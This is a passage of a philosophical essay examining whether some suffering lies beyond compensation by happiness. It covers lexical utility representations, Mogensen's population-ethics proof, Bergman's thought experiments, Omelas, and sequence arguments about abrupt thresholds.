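*Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* (Herzberg, 2009) covers a simple case. It keeps continuity among ordinary outcomes and adds an outcome so good that the slightest chance of it beats any ordinary gamble. Its examples include salvation in Pascal's wager and victory in a war. If the result is reversed, with torture as the special outcome, two numbers are enough to represent each gamble. One is minus the probability of torture, and the other is the expected value of the ordinary outcomes.

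A lexical threshold does not require completeness, the ability to compare every pair of outcomes. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, show that preferences satisfying a strong form of independence have a representation built from lexically ordered lists even when both completeness and continuity fail. So someone could have a lexical threshold even if they cannot say whether one torture is worse than another.

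### Why one ordinary number will not do

Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that if E and R can each take any value, no formula can combine them into a single real number without changing the ranking of outcomes.

Suppose there were such a formula, V. For any fixed E, the outcome (E, 1) is better than (E, 0), so V assigns it a higher number, and some fraction lies between the two numbers. The gaps for different values of E cannot overlap, because every outcome with a higher E ranks above every outcome with a lower one. Each value of E would therefore have its own fraction. But E can be any real number, and there are more real numbers than fractions, so no such V exists.

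The result depends on E varying continuously. If we measure extreme suffering only by the number of victims, n, one formula that works is

V = −n + R ÷ (2 + 2|R|)

where |R| is the size of R without its sign. The last term always lies between −½ and +½, so no change in R can make up for one more victim. This formula even works for the pairs in Bergman's proof, which count catastrophes in whole numbers. But it no longer adds up across people. Two separate groups, each with no victims and R = 1, score 0.25 each, while together they have R = 2 and score about 0.33. A utilitarian who wants the value of an outcome to be the sum of its parts can't use it.

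### Can anyone exploit the rule?

People who violate the conditions of expected utility theory may be vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to them but together leave them paying for something they could have kept for free. Bergman claims that people with lexical preferences are safe from this because they violate only the continuity condition.

He is right about sure losses, at least for someone who compares gambles by their expected values of E and R. Every gamble has a fixed pair of these values, and she never accepts a trade that leaves her with a worse pair. If she paid to end up with what she already had, E would stay the same and R would fall, so no series of trades she accepts can have that result. Someone who extends the rule to gambles in another way, for example by ignoring very small risks, would need a different proof.

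Gustafsson finds money pumps against people who violate completeness, transitivity or independence, but only a near-money pump against people who violate continuity. Suppose a woman who violates continuity is due to receive 1,000 units of happiness, with a one-in-a-trillion chance of torture instead. A trader offers to remove the risk in exchange for 999 units. She accepts, and would do so even if the risk were a trillion times smaller. The trader gains 999 units however small the risk, and almost certainly gives her nothing of use in return.

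But she does get a real reduction in the chance of torture for her money. Gustafsson is less certain that this is irrational than that paying for nothing is, though he still thinks the argument has force. He also allows that it may fail if someone can rationally care infinitely more about one thing than another. A person who puts torture beyond compensation would say that she does care that much, or close to it, so the argument is unlikely to persuade her. It does show how much money her view can lead her to spend.

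She is still vulnerable to threats, even if she is safe from bad trades. *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* describes a mugger who will cause one case of extreme suffering unless his victim inflicts slightly milder suffering on a million people. If she agrees, he can demand that she harm ten more people, and then ten more. With an intensity threshold, refusing never becomes the better choice, however many people he adds. A classical utilitarian can also give in to such a mugger, but she would refuse once the number of people was large enough.

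### Numbers smaller than any fraction

Someone who wants a single total can use a richer number system. Mathematicians have constructed systems that contain all the ordinary numbers and also infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive ordinary number. If ε is an infinitesimal, the rule becomes

V = E + εR

In Case B, accepting the trade changes V by −10,000 + 1,000,000ε. A million times an infinitesimal is still smaller than any positive fraction, so the total is negative and the rule rejects the trade. *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings* (Rizza, 2015) proves that a formula of this kind ranks all pairs in exactly the lexical order. The formula also adds up across people, unlike the one that used the number of victims.

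The new notation doesn't change any verdict as long as E and R are ordinary numbers. Any positive infinitesimal ε gives the same ranking, so it would be pointless to measure its size, whereas one might try to measure the constant k in weak negative utilitarianism. The systems differ only if infinite amounts are possible. Rizza notes that an infinitesimal times an infinitely large number can be an ordinary number or even infinite. An infinite amount of happiness might then make up for torture, unless the rule excludes such amounts.

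Describing lexical views in terms of infinity also makes them sound stranger than they are. Ord says they imply that some suffering is infinitely worse than suffering slightly below the threshold. Knutsson replies that a defender need only claim that some suffering is worse than certain other things, however many of them there are. The pair (E, R) supports his reply because it contains only ordinary numbers.

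### A ceiling on happiness

A ceiling on the total value of happiness, like the one in Arrhenius and Bykvist's theory, also puts some suffering beyond compensation. With a ceiling of 1 million units, to take an example of Knutsson's, enough happiness can outweigh suffering with a disvalue of 500,000, but none can outweigh suffering with a disvalue of 2 million. One formula for such a rule is

V = M × (1 − exp(−H ÷ M)) − S

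where M is the ceiling and H and S are again total happiness and total suffering. When H is small, each unit of happiness adds about 1 to V. As H grows, each further unit adds less, and the value of all happiness together never reaches M.

Suppose M is 1 million. In Case B about a million people start at welfare 10, so H is at least 10 million and happiness contributes about 999,955 to V. A million more units of happiness would add only about 29 to V, while the torture subtracts 10,000, so the rule rejects the trade. Adding more winners would not change this, because happiness can add only about 45 more to V before reaching the ceiling.

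But 46 headaches would also be beyond compensation in this world, and making up for a single headache would take about 22,000 units of happiness. Raising M to 1 billion brings that figure back down to about 1 unit, but the winners' gains in Case B are then worth about 990,000 and the rule permits the torture. It would take roughly 99,000 such tortures to exceed all the value that further happiness could add. A ceiling therefore acts more like a total threshold than an intensity threshold, because it puts large sums of suffering beyond compensation, whether of torture or of headaches. It also makes the happiness needed to make up for a headache depend on how happy everyone else is, including people the choice doesn't affect, so separability fails again.

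In return, the ceiling keeps continuity. V is an ordinary number, so someone who ranks gambles by its expected value satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, even though her rule lacks the Archimedean property. If M is 1 million, she would refuse an outcome in which one person is certain to be tortured, no matter how much the others gained. But she would accept a risk of that torture below about 1 in 350 so that a million people could each gain 1 unit.

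## Why think that any suffering is beyond compensation?

A rule that places torture beyond compensation can be coherent but wrong. Many of its defenders appeal to a vivid case, such as a happy city that depends on the misery of one child. Mogensen instead starts from general principles in "The Weight of Suffering" (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2024). He derives the conclusion that some lives are so bad that adding even one of them to the world makes things worse, however many wonderful lives come with it. He doesn't claim that we should accept this conclusion, and he finds it counterintuitive, according to Rhys Southan's *Summary* of the paper. He wants to know what people have to give up to avoid it.

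### Five premises

Mogensen ranks populations, which can differ in size as well as in how well people fare. Three of his premises concern the structure of the ranking. Completeness means that any two populations can be compared. Transitivity means that when population P ranks at least as high as Q, and Q at least as high as R, P also ranks at least as high as R. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. The third premise, separability, means that adding the same people to two populations doesn't change how those populations rank against each other.

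The other two concern bad lives. Call a life "barely bad" if it is almost, but not quite, worth living.

- The torture premise: some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of barely bad lives.
- The outweighing premise: however many good lives we add to the world, and however good they are, adding enough bad lives along with them makes the whole addition a change for the worse. This holds even if the bad lives are only barely bad.

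The torture premise appeals to people who dislike what the plain sum implies about large numbers. The philosopher Tim Mulgan imagines ten billion people who live long lives of pure agony. If each of these lives has a value of −10,000 and a barely bad life has a value of −1, the plain sum ranks the ten billion lives of agony as better than any population of more than 100 trillion barely bad lives. Philosophers call this the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, and Mulgan finds it at least as hard to accept as Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. Calvin Baker observes in *Non-Archimedean population axiologies* that much of the appeal of lexical views is that they avoid such conclusions.

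Mogensen expects many people to accept the outweighing premise because they think no lives are so valuable that we should accept any number of lives not worth living for their sake. He admits that people may be less sure when the bad lives are only slightly bad.

### From ten billion tortured lives to one

The proof first reduces the claim about many tortured lives to a claim about one. Suppose it is false that one tortured life is worse than any number of barely bad lives, however large. Then for some number of barely bad lives, say a trillion, one tortured life is not worse than all of them together. By completeness, it is at least as good.

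If we add a second tortured life to both sides of this comparison, separability implies that two tortured lives are at least as good as one tortured life plus a trillion barely bad ones. If we instead add a trillion barely bad lives to both sides, separability implies that one tortured life plus a trillion barely bad ones is at least as good as two trillion barely bad ones. By transitivity, two tortured lives are at least as good as two trillion barely bad lives.

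We can repeat these steps with a third tortured life, a fourth, and so on, until we conclude that ten billion tortured lives are at least as good as ten billion trillion barely bad ones. If ten billion is the number in the torture premise, this is a contradiction. The same contradiction follows whatever number replaces a trillion, so one tortured life must be worse than any number of barely bad lives.

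The second half of the proof brings in happiness. Imagine adding a trillion blissful lives to the world. By the outweighing premise, some number of barely bad lives, perhaps a quadrillion, would make the whole addition a change for the worse. But one tortured life is worse than that quadrillion, so putting it in their place makes the result worse still. It would therefore be better to add nobody than to add a trillion blissful lives and one tortured one. In symbols, with X for the existing population, Y for the good lives, n for the number of barely bad lives L, and T for the tortured life:

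X ≻ X + Y + nL ≻ X + Y + T

where ≻ means "is better than". Y can be any number of good lives, at any level.

With one more assumption, the result also applies to Case B, where one person's torture brings a million others 1 unit each and the same people exist whatever happens. Suppose that the victim's life, at −9,990, counts as tortured. If X is an empty world, the proof implies that an empty world is better than one with the victim and a million people at 11. A world with a million and one people at 10 is surely at least as good as an empty one. By transitivity, refusing the trade is better.

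The proof doesn't specify where the tortured level lies, so −9,990 might not be bad enough. It also covers only whole lives, so it doesn't apply to torture within a life that is good overall. Someone could apply the proof to hours instead of lives, but would then need to defend the premises as claims about hours.

Anyone who accepts the torture premise already holds that one kind of bad life takes priority over another, however many lives of each kind there are. The proof extends this priority over barely bad lives to good lives too, but it gives a classical utilitarian no reason to accept any such priority.

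### What each way out costs

Few philosophers would give up transitivity. John Broome thinks it is true by the meaning of "better than", and Mogensen says he cannot take its denial seriously. But Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have argued against it.

A rule that gives up separability can keep the torture premise and still let happiness compensate for a tortured life. Averaging, for example, ranks ten billion lives at −10,000 below any number of lives at −1. Yet if a million people are at 10, adding one life at −10,000 and a million at 30 raises the average to almost 20. But averaging gives bad results for populations in hell, and under any rule without separability, whether adding someone is an improvement can depend on unaffected people, even the ancient Egyptians.

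Completeness is easier to give up. Perhaps some populations are so different that neither is better and they aren't exactly equal either. The first half of the proof then fails, because even if one tortured life isn't worse than some number of barely bad ones, we can no longer infer that it is at least as good. The second half still works if we replace the single life with the whole group from the torture premise, but it then supports only the weaker conclusion that some number of tortured lives is beyond compensation.

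That number might be Mulgan's ten billion. But Mogensen cites an estimate that, even on conservative assumptions, the expected number of future people is 10 to the power 28, which is a billion billion times larger. He also shows in a footnote that a claim about single lives still holds without completeness: adding one tortured life along with any number of good lives is never at least as good as adding nobody, though it may not be worse.

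Anyone who prefers a finite weight would naturally reject the torture premise. Weak negative utilitarians reject it, and so do prioritarians who use the exponential function, although the number of lives involved can become absurd. If the function's parameter *a* is 0.1, the number of barely bad lives needed to be worse than ten billion lives at −10,000 is more than 440 digits long. But rejecting the premise means accepting the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson, who wrote a standard book on population ethics, could not see what was repugnant about it. Mogensen suggests that his proof may itself be a reason to accept the conclusion.

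Anyone who rejects both the torture premise and the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion must give up completeness, the claim that every pair of populations is comparable. Rejecting both means holding that a large enough group of tortured lives is neither always worse than a group of barely bad lives, whatever the second group's size, nor ever better. If completeness holds and the tortured group is never better, the barely bad group is always at least as good. If the tortured group also isn't always worse, the two must be equally bad at some size of the barely bad group. Adding one more barely bad life then makes that group worse than the tortured group, which contradicts the claim that the tortured group is never better.

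So the two groups have to be incomparable at large sizes. If we keep the outweighing premise, there is then some number of tortured lives that is never at least as good to add as nobody, however many blissful lives are added with them. If the future will contain that many tortured lives, it wouldn't be worse for all sentient life to end now. Mogensen expects most people to dislike this almost as much as the original conclusion.

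The most natural way to deny the outweighing premise is to say that some lives are so good that creating them justifies creating any number of barely bad lives. One theory with this result is lexical total utilitarianism, which gives deeply important goods priority over trivial ones. Tortured lives might then be compensated for, but only by the very best lives.

Mogensen thinks this premise also matters because barely bad lives may be extremely common. A cod can produce a million young, almost all of which die before they mature. If such short lives are bad, their brevity probably keeps them from being very bad. American farms produced nearly 9 billion chickens for meat in 2007. The agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk judged that these birds' lives were on average worth living, and Mogensen suspects that if they were wrong, they weren't far wrong. If the outweighing premise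 is true, animals like these could easily make the world bad on balance, but if it is false, an optimist can say that the best human lives outweigh them, however many there are.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"*, by Vinding, objects that Mogensen's paper repeatedly calls the implications of accepting its conclusion "disturbing" but doesn't use that word for the implications of rejecting it. The complaint is fair, because anyone who avoids the conclusion by accepting the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion has to prefer ten billion lives of agony to a large enough number of lives that are nearly worth living, and many people would find that disturbing too.

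### A being who lives every life

Mogensen's proof is about trades between people, but Bergman, who devised the two-number rule that counts catastrophes first, argues from a trade within a single stream of experience. He imagines a being that makes no logical errors, knows exactly what every possible experience feels like, and cares only about its own pleasure and suffering. It will live every life in whichever outcome it chooses. Bergman assumes that only pleasure and suffering matter morally, so the best choice for this being is also the morally best one.

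Bergman imagines offering a being 70 years of the worst conceivable torture, followed by any amount of bliss. He would refuse the deal and believes he would still refuse it if he were ideally rational. He also thinks that if he had accepted, he would call it a terrible mistake even after the torture was over. He presents these judgments as evidence rather than proof.

The thought experiment has an advantage over Case B, which people may reject because it seems unfair to make one person suffer for other people's pleasure. Here, the same being gets both the torture and the bliss, so a refusal must come from a judgment that the bliss doesn't make up for the torture, not from concern about fairness.

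But the being's choice may not be independent evidence for that judgment. Bergman specifies that it cares about pleasure and suffering in exact proportion to their significance. If 70 years of torture has a finite significance on the same scale as bliss, the being will accept the torture once offered enough bliss, but if no such scale exists, it may refuse. To predict its choice, we already have to know whether bliss can compensate for torture. We can only consult our own reactions, which have several possible explanations.

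One explanation is that people can imagine terrible things more easily than wonderful ones. *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism*, written in reply to Bergman, grants that it is easy to understand the horror of torture but very hard to picture 1,000 years of bliss. Bergman argues that we also underestimate suffering, because most people who write about agony are comfortable at the time, and even people who have been through it can't fully recreate it in memory.

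He may be right that both extremes are hard to imagine, but bliss is harder because the amount on offer has no upper limit. Suppose an hour of the torture counts for 10,000 units and an hour of the bliss for 100. Under the plain sum, about 7,000 years of bliss make up for 70 years of torture. If suffering is weighted three times as heavily, it takes about 21,000 years. If an hour of the torture counts for a billion units, it takes about 700 million years under the plain sum. Hardly anyone can feel the difference between 7,000 years and 700 million, let alone between either and a number of years with a hundred digits.

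A reader of Bergman's essay pointed out that if a refusal feels equally certain at every number, it could mean that no amount of bliss is enough, or that the required amount is too large to imagine. A defender of a steep but finite weight can also refuse every offer that anyone could describe in ordinary terms. Bergman thinks the difference often matters little in practice, which may be true. But his thought experiment is supposed to show that no amount would be enough, and we can't tell from our reactions which is the case.

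Another explanation is evolutionary. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a few seconds, by being eaten, but it can gain only a little at a time, even from mating. So natural selection may have made us treat extreme suffering as more urgent than any reward, whether or not anything can compensate for it. Bergman accepts that this argument has some force, but replies that evolution also gave us feelings of loyalty and fairness, and that we can examine such feelings and keep the ones that track something true. For example, people have decided on reflection that strangers matter as much as relatives, even though evolution made them favour their relatives.

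This reply shows that a feeling can be correct even if it evolved. But our reaction to the torture would then need some other support, and the idealised being doesn't provide it, because the people guessing what this unbiased being would choose are biased.

Bergman looks for that support in the reports of people who have suffered terribly. He quotes a patient with cluster headaches, attacks of extreme pain around one eye, who said he had thought of jumping off his building if the pain didn't stop. Bergman argues that if someone in such pain says no happiness would be worth it, whether this is true needn't depend on how good pleasure can get.

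These reports are strong evidence of how bad the suffering is, but weaker evidence about whether anything could compensate for it, because a person in agony can hardly think about anything else. The same patient said that he gets through the attacks because he knows they will end and won't return for years. That looks a little like accepting some agony for the sake of the rest of his life. Bergman warns against reading too much into this, because researchers can interview only the people who chose to go on living.

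Thoughtful people also disagree about the offer. One utilitarian replied that he would take it "in a heartbeat" and felt no inclination to refuse. Another thought the ideal being should accept. Bergman says that people who would refuse, but expect an ideally rational version of themselves to accept, need to explain why. The being has full information and no reason to deceive itself, so its choice ought to be close to what they want most deeply. This argument gives people who share his reaction some reason to trust it, but it gives no one else a reason to refuse. Bergman says he would be fairly satisfied if his critics disagreed with him only on this point.

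Changing the offer can also change people's answers. Someone who refuses 70 years of torture might accept 70 seconds of it for a million years of bliss. Others might accept the torture if their families could have the bliss. A rule that applies its threshold to each moment of suffering treats all these deals alike, if the 70 seconds are bad enough to cross the threshold. Refusing the 70-year version therefore gives little support to the much stronger claim that an hour or a minute of torture is beyond compensation. After publishing his essay, Bergman wrote that he had moved somewhat towards rejecting that stronger claim, because of cases in which two kinds of suffering differ only slightly.

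Bergman also argues that if happiness can compensate for any suffering, then a plan that includes boiling someone alive for a trillion years is an improvement as long as it also creates enough happy people, and utilitarians would have to carry it out. He says that many of his utilitarian friends recoil from this, although they accept causing suffering when it is the only way to prevent more of it. They might recoil because they think the resulting world would be worse, or because they think it would be wrong to do that to anyone, even to make the world better.

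### The child in Omelas

Ursula K. Le Guin's short story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973) is ambiguous in the same way. The people of a beautiful city are deeply content, but only as long as one child stays locked in a filthy room, starving and covered in sores. All the citizens eventually learn this. Most come to accept it, but a few walk out of the city alone and never return.

Le Guin took the idea from the philosopher William James. In *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life* (1891), James imagines a world in which millions are permanently happy on the one condition that "a certain lost soul" far away leads a life of lonely torture. Jamie Mayerfeld used James's version to support the view that some suffering is so deep that no amount of bliss can compensate for it.

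Mogensen thinks the story gives little support to this view. Readers who sympathise with the people who leave probably do so because they think the city is wronging the child. Someone can believe that using an innocent child in this way is always wrong without believing that the city, child included, is worse than an empty plain. Walking away also does nothing for the child, so it makes much more sense as a refusal to take part in a wrong than as an attempt to bring about a better outcome.

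James's wording fits this reading. He asks what except a special kind of emotion could make us feel how hideous it would be to enjoy such happiness after deliberately accepting the bargain. He calls accepting and enjoying the deal hideous, but he doesn't claim that a world with the happy millions and the lost soul is worse than a world with neither.

Mayerfeld says his reaction stays the same when nobody uses the victim as a means to anyone's happiness. Mogensen tests this by imagining the child in a distant country, where her suffering no longer benefits the people of Omelas but the effort to save her would destroy their city. In this case, it no longer seems obvious to him that the city's happiness doesn't justify letting her suffering continue.

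Vinding has two objections to this test. Destroying a city may involve killing people or frustrating everything they care about, which could be very bad even if happiness can't make up for agony. The test also starts with a city that already exists, and people tend to favour whatever already exists. He would rather start with nobody and ask whether it would be better to create the city and the child together. This question is closer to the one Mogensen's proof answers. But we would still be creating a victim, so people could again refuse because they think this would wrong her.

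A cleaner version would leave out the choice. Suppose there are two distant planets that nobody made or can reach. One is empty. The other has a city as happy as Omelas and a child in agony. Nobody there caused the child's agony, knows about it or could relieve it. It is much less obvious that the empty planet is better. Someone who still thinks so has an intuition about outcomes, but the story alone doesn't show how many readers would agree.

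Vinding adds that the child's suffering in Omelas is far from the worst possible. A defender of a threshold could set it at much worse suffering than hers and accept that the city's happiness compensates for her misery. This protects the view against objections from people who would tolerate Omelas, but it also means that sympathy for those who walk away is no evidence for a threshold that extreme.

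### Would a threshold favour extinction?

Mogensen thinks the greatest drawback of his conclusion is that it seems to make human extinction desirable. If people continue to exist, someone will almost certainly live a tortured life eventually. On his view, no number of good lives could make up for that, so it would be better if nobody were ever born again. R. N. Smart raised a similar objection to negative utilitarianism in 1958, and *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* applies it to lexical thresholds, since there is some chance of extreme suffering as long as anyone is alive.

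One reply is to set the threshold so low that we can reasonably doubt whether anyone will ever live a life below it. But then happiness can compensate for every torture that has actually happened, and ruling this out was the main reason for wanting a threshold. Mogensen's other reply is that a ranking of populations doesn't determine what we should do. We may have strong reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on which population is best, perhaps because our own projects have meaning only if others come after us. If so, the ranking doesn't imply a duty to end the human race. But this reply doesn't help someone who objects to the ranking itself and thinks that a future with billions of flourishing people and one tortured life is better than no future at all.

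Vinding argues that even the ranking needn't favour extinction. The conclusion compares tortured lives only with good ones, so someone who accepts it can also hold that killing people, or frustrating their deepest wishes, is bad enough to weigh against tortured lives. A violent end would then be very different from a voluntary one. He doubts it would be bad at all if everyone freely decided not to have children. Human survival might also reduce extreme suffering, for instance if we abolished it among people and wild animals. If we died out and life evolved again, there might be nobody to prevent its suffering. He acknowledges that these are guesses, and human survival could instead increase extreme suffering.

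## Does a threshold create an abrupt jump?

Pain seems to get worse by degrees, so any threshold is likely to fall between two pains that feel almost the same. Critics of lexical thresholds use this in a sequence argument, which goes from torture down to a mild ache in small steps.

Suppose each person's pain lasts an hour, and we rate its intensity from 10 for torture to 0.1 for a mild ache, in steps of 0.1. A thousand people suffering at 9.9 seems worse than one person suffering at 10, and a million people at 9.8 seems worse than a thousand at 9.9. If we multiply the number of people by a thousand at each step, we reach the mild ache after 99 steps, with 10^297 people. If every step makes things worse and "worse than" is transitive, all those aches together are worse than the torture.

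Someone who thinks no number of aches could be worse than the torture has to reject transitivity or at least one of the steps. Requiring more people at each step doesn't avoid this, because the argument works with any multiplier. With an intensity threshold at 5, the step from 5 to 4.9 fails, because one person at 5 is worse than any number of people at 4.9, although the two pains feel nearly alike.

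Larry Temkin, Alastair Norcross and Stuart Rachels published early sequence arguments between 1996 and 1998 (Knutsson 2021, *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory*). Some versions use heat instead of felt pain. Vinding describes one, inspired by the writer Brian Tomasik, that starts with a day of burning at 500 degrees Celsius, continues with ten days at 490 and a hundred days at 480, and ends with 10 to the power 45 days at 50 degrees. Given Vinding's point about long exposure to heat, the last outcome contains far more than mild discomfort. The version above avoids this problem, because nobody at the end of the chain has more than an hour's ache.

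### What the theorem proves

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, prove that a chain like this must contain a break of some kind. They state their results for goods, but the same proofs work for harms. A harm can outrank a lesser harm in two ways:

- Strongly: a single case of the greater harm is worse than any number of cases of the lesser one.
- Weakly: some number of cases of the greater harm is worse than any number of cases of the lesser one.

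Torture strongly outranks headaches if one torture is worse than any number of headaches, and only weakly outranks them if it takes three tortures to be worse than any number of them. James Griffin drew this distinction in 1986 and called the strong relation "trumping" and the weak one "discontinuity".

For harms, the central theorem is that in any finite chain whose first member weakly outranks its last, some member weakly outranks the next one. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz make these assumptions:

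- "At least as bad as" is complete and transitive.
- Any finite number of harms can form a combined whole, including any number of harms of the same type, and the ranking covers these wholes too.
- Harms of the same type are equally bad, and swapping one for another never changes how bad a whole is.
- One more harm of the same type always makes things worse.

They don't assume that the badness of a whole is the sum of the badness of its parts.

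A chain of three harms, torture, migraine and ache, is enough to show how the proof works. Suppose that three tortures are worse than any number of aches. If they are also worse than any number of migraines, torture weakly outranks migraine. Otherwise, by completeness, some number of migraines, say a million, is at least as bad as the three tortures. By transitivity, those million migraines are worse than any number of aches, so migraine weakly outranks ache. In a longer chain, we can repeat this reasoning with the remaining harms until we find one that weakly outranks the next.

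A weak break is less dramatic than it may sound. *Value Superiority* gives an example with three objects whose values are 5, 3 and 2. If we apply it to harms, one torture has a badness of 5, one migraine 3 and one ache 2, and each further case of the same pain adds half as much as the one before. The total for aches never reaches 4, so a single torture is worse than any number of them. But three migraines come to 5.25 and are worse than one torture, and three aches come to 3.5 and are worse than one migraine. There is therefore a strong break between torture and ache, but not between torture and migraine or between migraine and ache. This is why Arrhenius and Rabinowicz could conclude in an earlier paper, *Millian superiorities*, that the unavoidable breaks are less drastic than people had suggested.

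But avoiding strong breaks in this way requires a ceiling on the total badness of some pains. In the example, the first ache adds 2, while the tenth adds only about 0.004. Karsten Klint Jensen proved that if a single number represents the badness of each outcome, the total badness of any pain that another pain outranks must stay below some limit. How much a headache matters then depends on how many other people have headaches, which violates separability.

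If we keep separability, the break is strong, meaning that a single harm above it is worse than any number of harms below it. Cato (2026), in *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority*, assumes only that replacing part of a whole with something at least as good always gives a whole at least as good. For harms, "bad" replaces "good". Suppose that three tortures are worse than any number of aches, but a billion aches are at least as bad as one torture. We can replace the three tortures one at a time, each with a billion aches, and no replacement makes things less bad. Three billion aches are therefore at least as bad as three tortures, which contradicts the first supposition. So if three tortures are worse than any number of aches, one torture is too. Mogensen's proof used the same method to get from ten billion tortured lives to one.

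Combined with a result of Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, this means that the chain must contain some pain of which one case is worse than any number of cases of the next, milder pain. A defender of a threshold can either accept this strong break or give up separability and accept weak breaks.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think that weak breaks may be tolerable in some areas but not others. If a good life includes achievements and other goods besides pleasure, small steps might lead to something that no amount of the lesser good could match. They find it harder to believe that enough pleasure of one intensity is better than any amount of slightly less intense pleasure. Chains of pain resemble the pleasure example much more, so the theorem is a serious problem for a threshold based on intensity.

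### Several smaller breaks

*Lexical views without abrupt breaks* (Vinding, 2020) answers the sequence argument by distinguishing strong breaks from weak ones. Suppose that three seconds of torment are worse than any number of stubbed toes, but one second is not. We can then build a chain from one stubbed toe to one, two and three seconds of torment. Enough stubbed toes are worse than one second of torment, and two episodes of two seconds are worse than one of three, because they add up to four seconds. But no number of stubbed toes is worse than three seconds of torment.

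This refutes a sequence argument that assumes only that enough of the milder pain is worse than one case of the more severe pain. The argument at the start of this section uses the stronger premise that for any number of people at one level, some number at the next level down is worse. On Vinding's view, this premise is false for torment and stubbed toes, since only more torment can outweigh three seconds of torment. If we connect those two pains by a series of small steps, the theorem implies that there is a weak break somewhere in the series.

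Proponents of the view also have to specify whether the three seconds must all happen to one person. If the seconds can be spread across three people, then whether stubbed toes can outweigh one person's second of torment depends on whether two strangers are in torment elsewhere. A total threshold has the same odd consequence.

If all three seconds must happen to the same person, two people's two-second episodes no longer add up to one four-second episode. We then have to treat each person's episode as a separate harm. If comparisons across people are also separable, the strong break returns, but it now comes from a small difference in duration instead of intensity. For example, three seconds of torment for one person might be worse than two seconds for each of any number of people.

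Vinding also suggests that enough stubbed toes might outweigh one method of torture, but not three methods used at once. This may describe how suffering becomes unbearable better than a cutoff on a scale of intensity does. But if three methods used on one person are worse than any number of stubbed toes, the same reasoning applies to a chain that adds methods gradually.

### Compensation that rises without limit

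Bergman answers the objection differently. On his view, the happiness needed to make up for suffering rises faster and faster as the suffering approaches the threshold, and it has no upper limit. He doesn't commit himself to a formula, but one with the right shape is

happiness needed = s ÷ (5 − s)

where s is the intensity of one person's suffering and 5 is the threshold.

| Intensity of suffering | Happiness needed |
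|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 4.9 | 49 |
| 4.99 | 499 |
| 4.999 | 4,999 |
| 5 or more | No amount is enough |

This curve removes one kind of jump, in which 4 units of happiness might make up for suffering at 4.999 but no amount could make up for suffering at 5. Instead, the amount needed grows without limit as suffering approaches 5. Bergman says that the radical part of his view therefore lies below the threshold, where some suffering already requires more happiness than anyone could ever create. For example, if the universe could hold only a million units of happiness, nothing could in practice make up for suffering above about 4.999995.

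But the curve smooths only the exchange between suffering and happiness, and leaves the break between harms in place. Outweighing the suffering of a million people at 4.999 takes 4.999 billion units of happiness, while no amount is enough for one person at 5. The one person's suffering therefore still counts as worse than the million's, and would count as worse than that of a trillion people at 4.999.

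A defender can't avoid this by saying that the amount of happiness needed to make up for suffering doesn't measure how bad the suffering is. Suppose the suffering of the million people at 4.999 were at least as bad as that of the one person at 5. Some amount of happiness makes up for the million's suffering. By separability and transitivity, the same happiness would also make up for the one person's suffering, since that would be no worse. The threshold rules this out, so the million's suffering can't be at least as bad.

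One reader of Bergman's essay pointed out that on a view like his, there is no most intense suffering that happiness can still make up for. For any level below 5, there is a higher one that is also below 5, so no two adjacent levels lie on opposite sides of the threshold. That is true, but a sequence argument needs only two levels, one on each side, that feel almost the same, and we can choose them as close together as we like.

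Another reader offered a choice between two futures. The first contains 70 years of suffering beyond the threshold, followed by a trillion happy human lives and a trillion happy pig lives. In the second, the suffering beyond the threshold is an hour shorter, but all the later humans and pigs suffer just short of the threshold. Bergman's view seems to favour the second future. He agreed that cases like this are the most important objections to his view.

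Bergman's best reply was that a tiny change in what causes suffering may produce a huge change in how it feels, so suffering just short of the threshold may feel very different from suffering beyond it. He admitted that if tiny changes in the cause produce only tiny changes in the feeling, this more or less disproves his claim that some suffering is beyond compensation.

A reader raised a comparison with heat. The nerve endings that respond to painful heat start firing at around 40 degrees, so a small rise in temperature can sharply increase pain. But the pain can still rise gradually once they start firing. The threshold would avoid separating two similar pains only if there were a gap in the feeling itself. For example, if people could feel pain at 4 and at 7 but never in between, a threshold at 5 would fall in that gap. But many pains seem to fade from agony to a dull ache without skipping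 any levels, so such a gap is hard to believe in.

### A choice between two thresholds

*Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* argues that every lexical threshold must depend on either the intensity of suffering or its total amount, and that each option has an unacceptable result.

An intensity threshold implies that a world in which a billion people suffer just below the line is better than one in which a single person suffers just above it. The essay compares this with a case that troubles classical utilitarians, in which enough slightly happy lives make up for many terrible ones. In that case at least someone gains, whereas making a billion people suffer to spare one person slightly worse suffering only adds suffering.

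A total threshold avoids this, because when happiness is equal it ranks outcomes by how much suffering they contain. A million people suffering at 4.999 is then much worse than one at 5, and the chain from torture to a mild ache has no break. But the jump reappears when suffering is traded against happiness. Whether stepping on a Lego brick to bring joy to millions makes things better or worse can depend on suffering long ago or far away, as with the paperclip and the ice cream.

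Bergman objects that the argument against intensity thresholds begs the question by assuming that a world with a billion sufferers contains more suffering than a world with one extreme sufferer. On his view, the world with extreme suffering contains more in the sense that matters. This is a fair complaint about the word "more", but the argument doesn't depend on that word. We can describe a billion people, each in a state almost as bad as the single victim's, and ask whether it would really be better to spare the one victim than the billion.

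A comment under the essay, evidently by Bergman, adds an analogy. If we start at 1 and subtract ⅓, then 1/9, then 1/27 and so on, the number keeps falling but never reaches 0.2. Similarly, extreme suffering could keep getting milder without ever becoming suffering that happiness can make up for. But the number stays above 0.2 only because the subtractions shrink so quickly. If we subtracted 0.01 each time, we would reach 0.2 in 80 steps. The analogy would help only if no finite series of small steps led from torture to an ache, and a pain that fades smoothly from one to the other within an hour seems to provide such a series.

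### A blurred line

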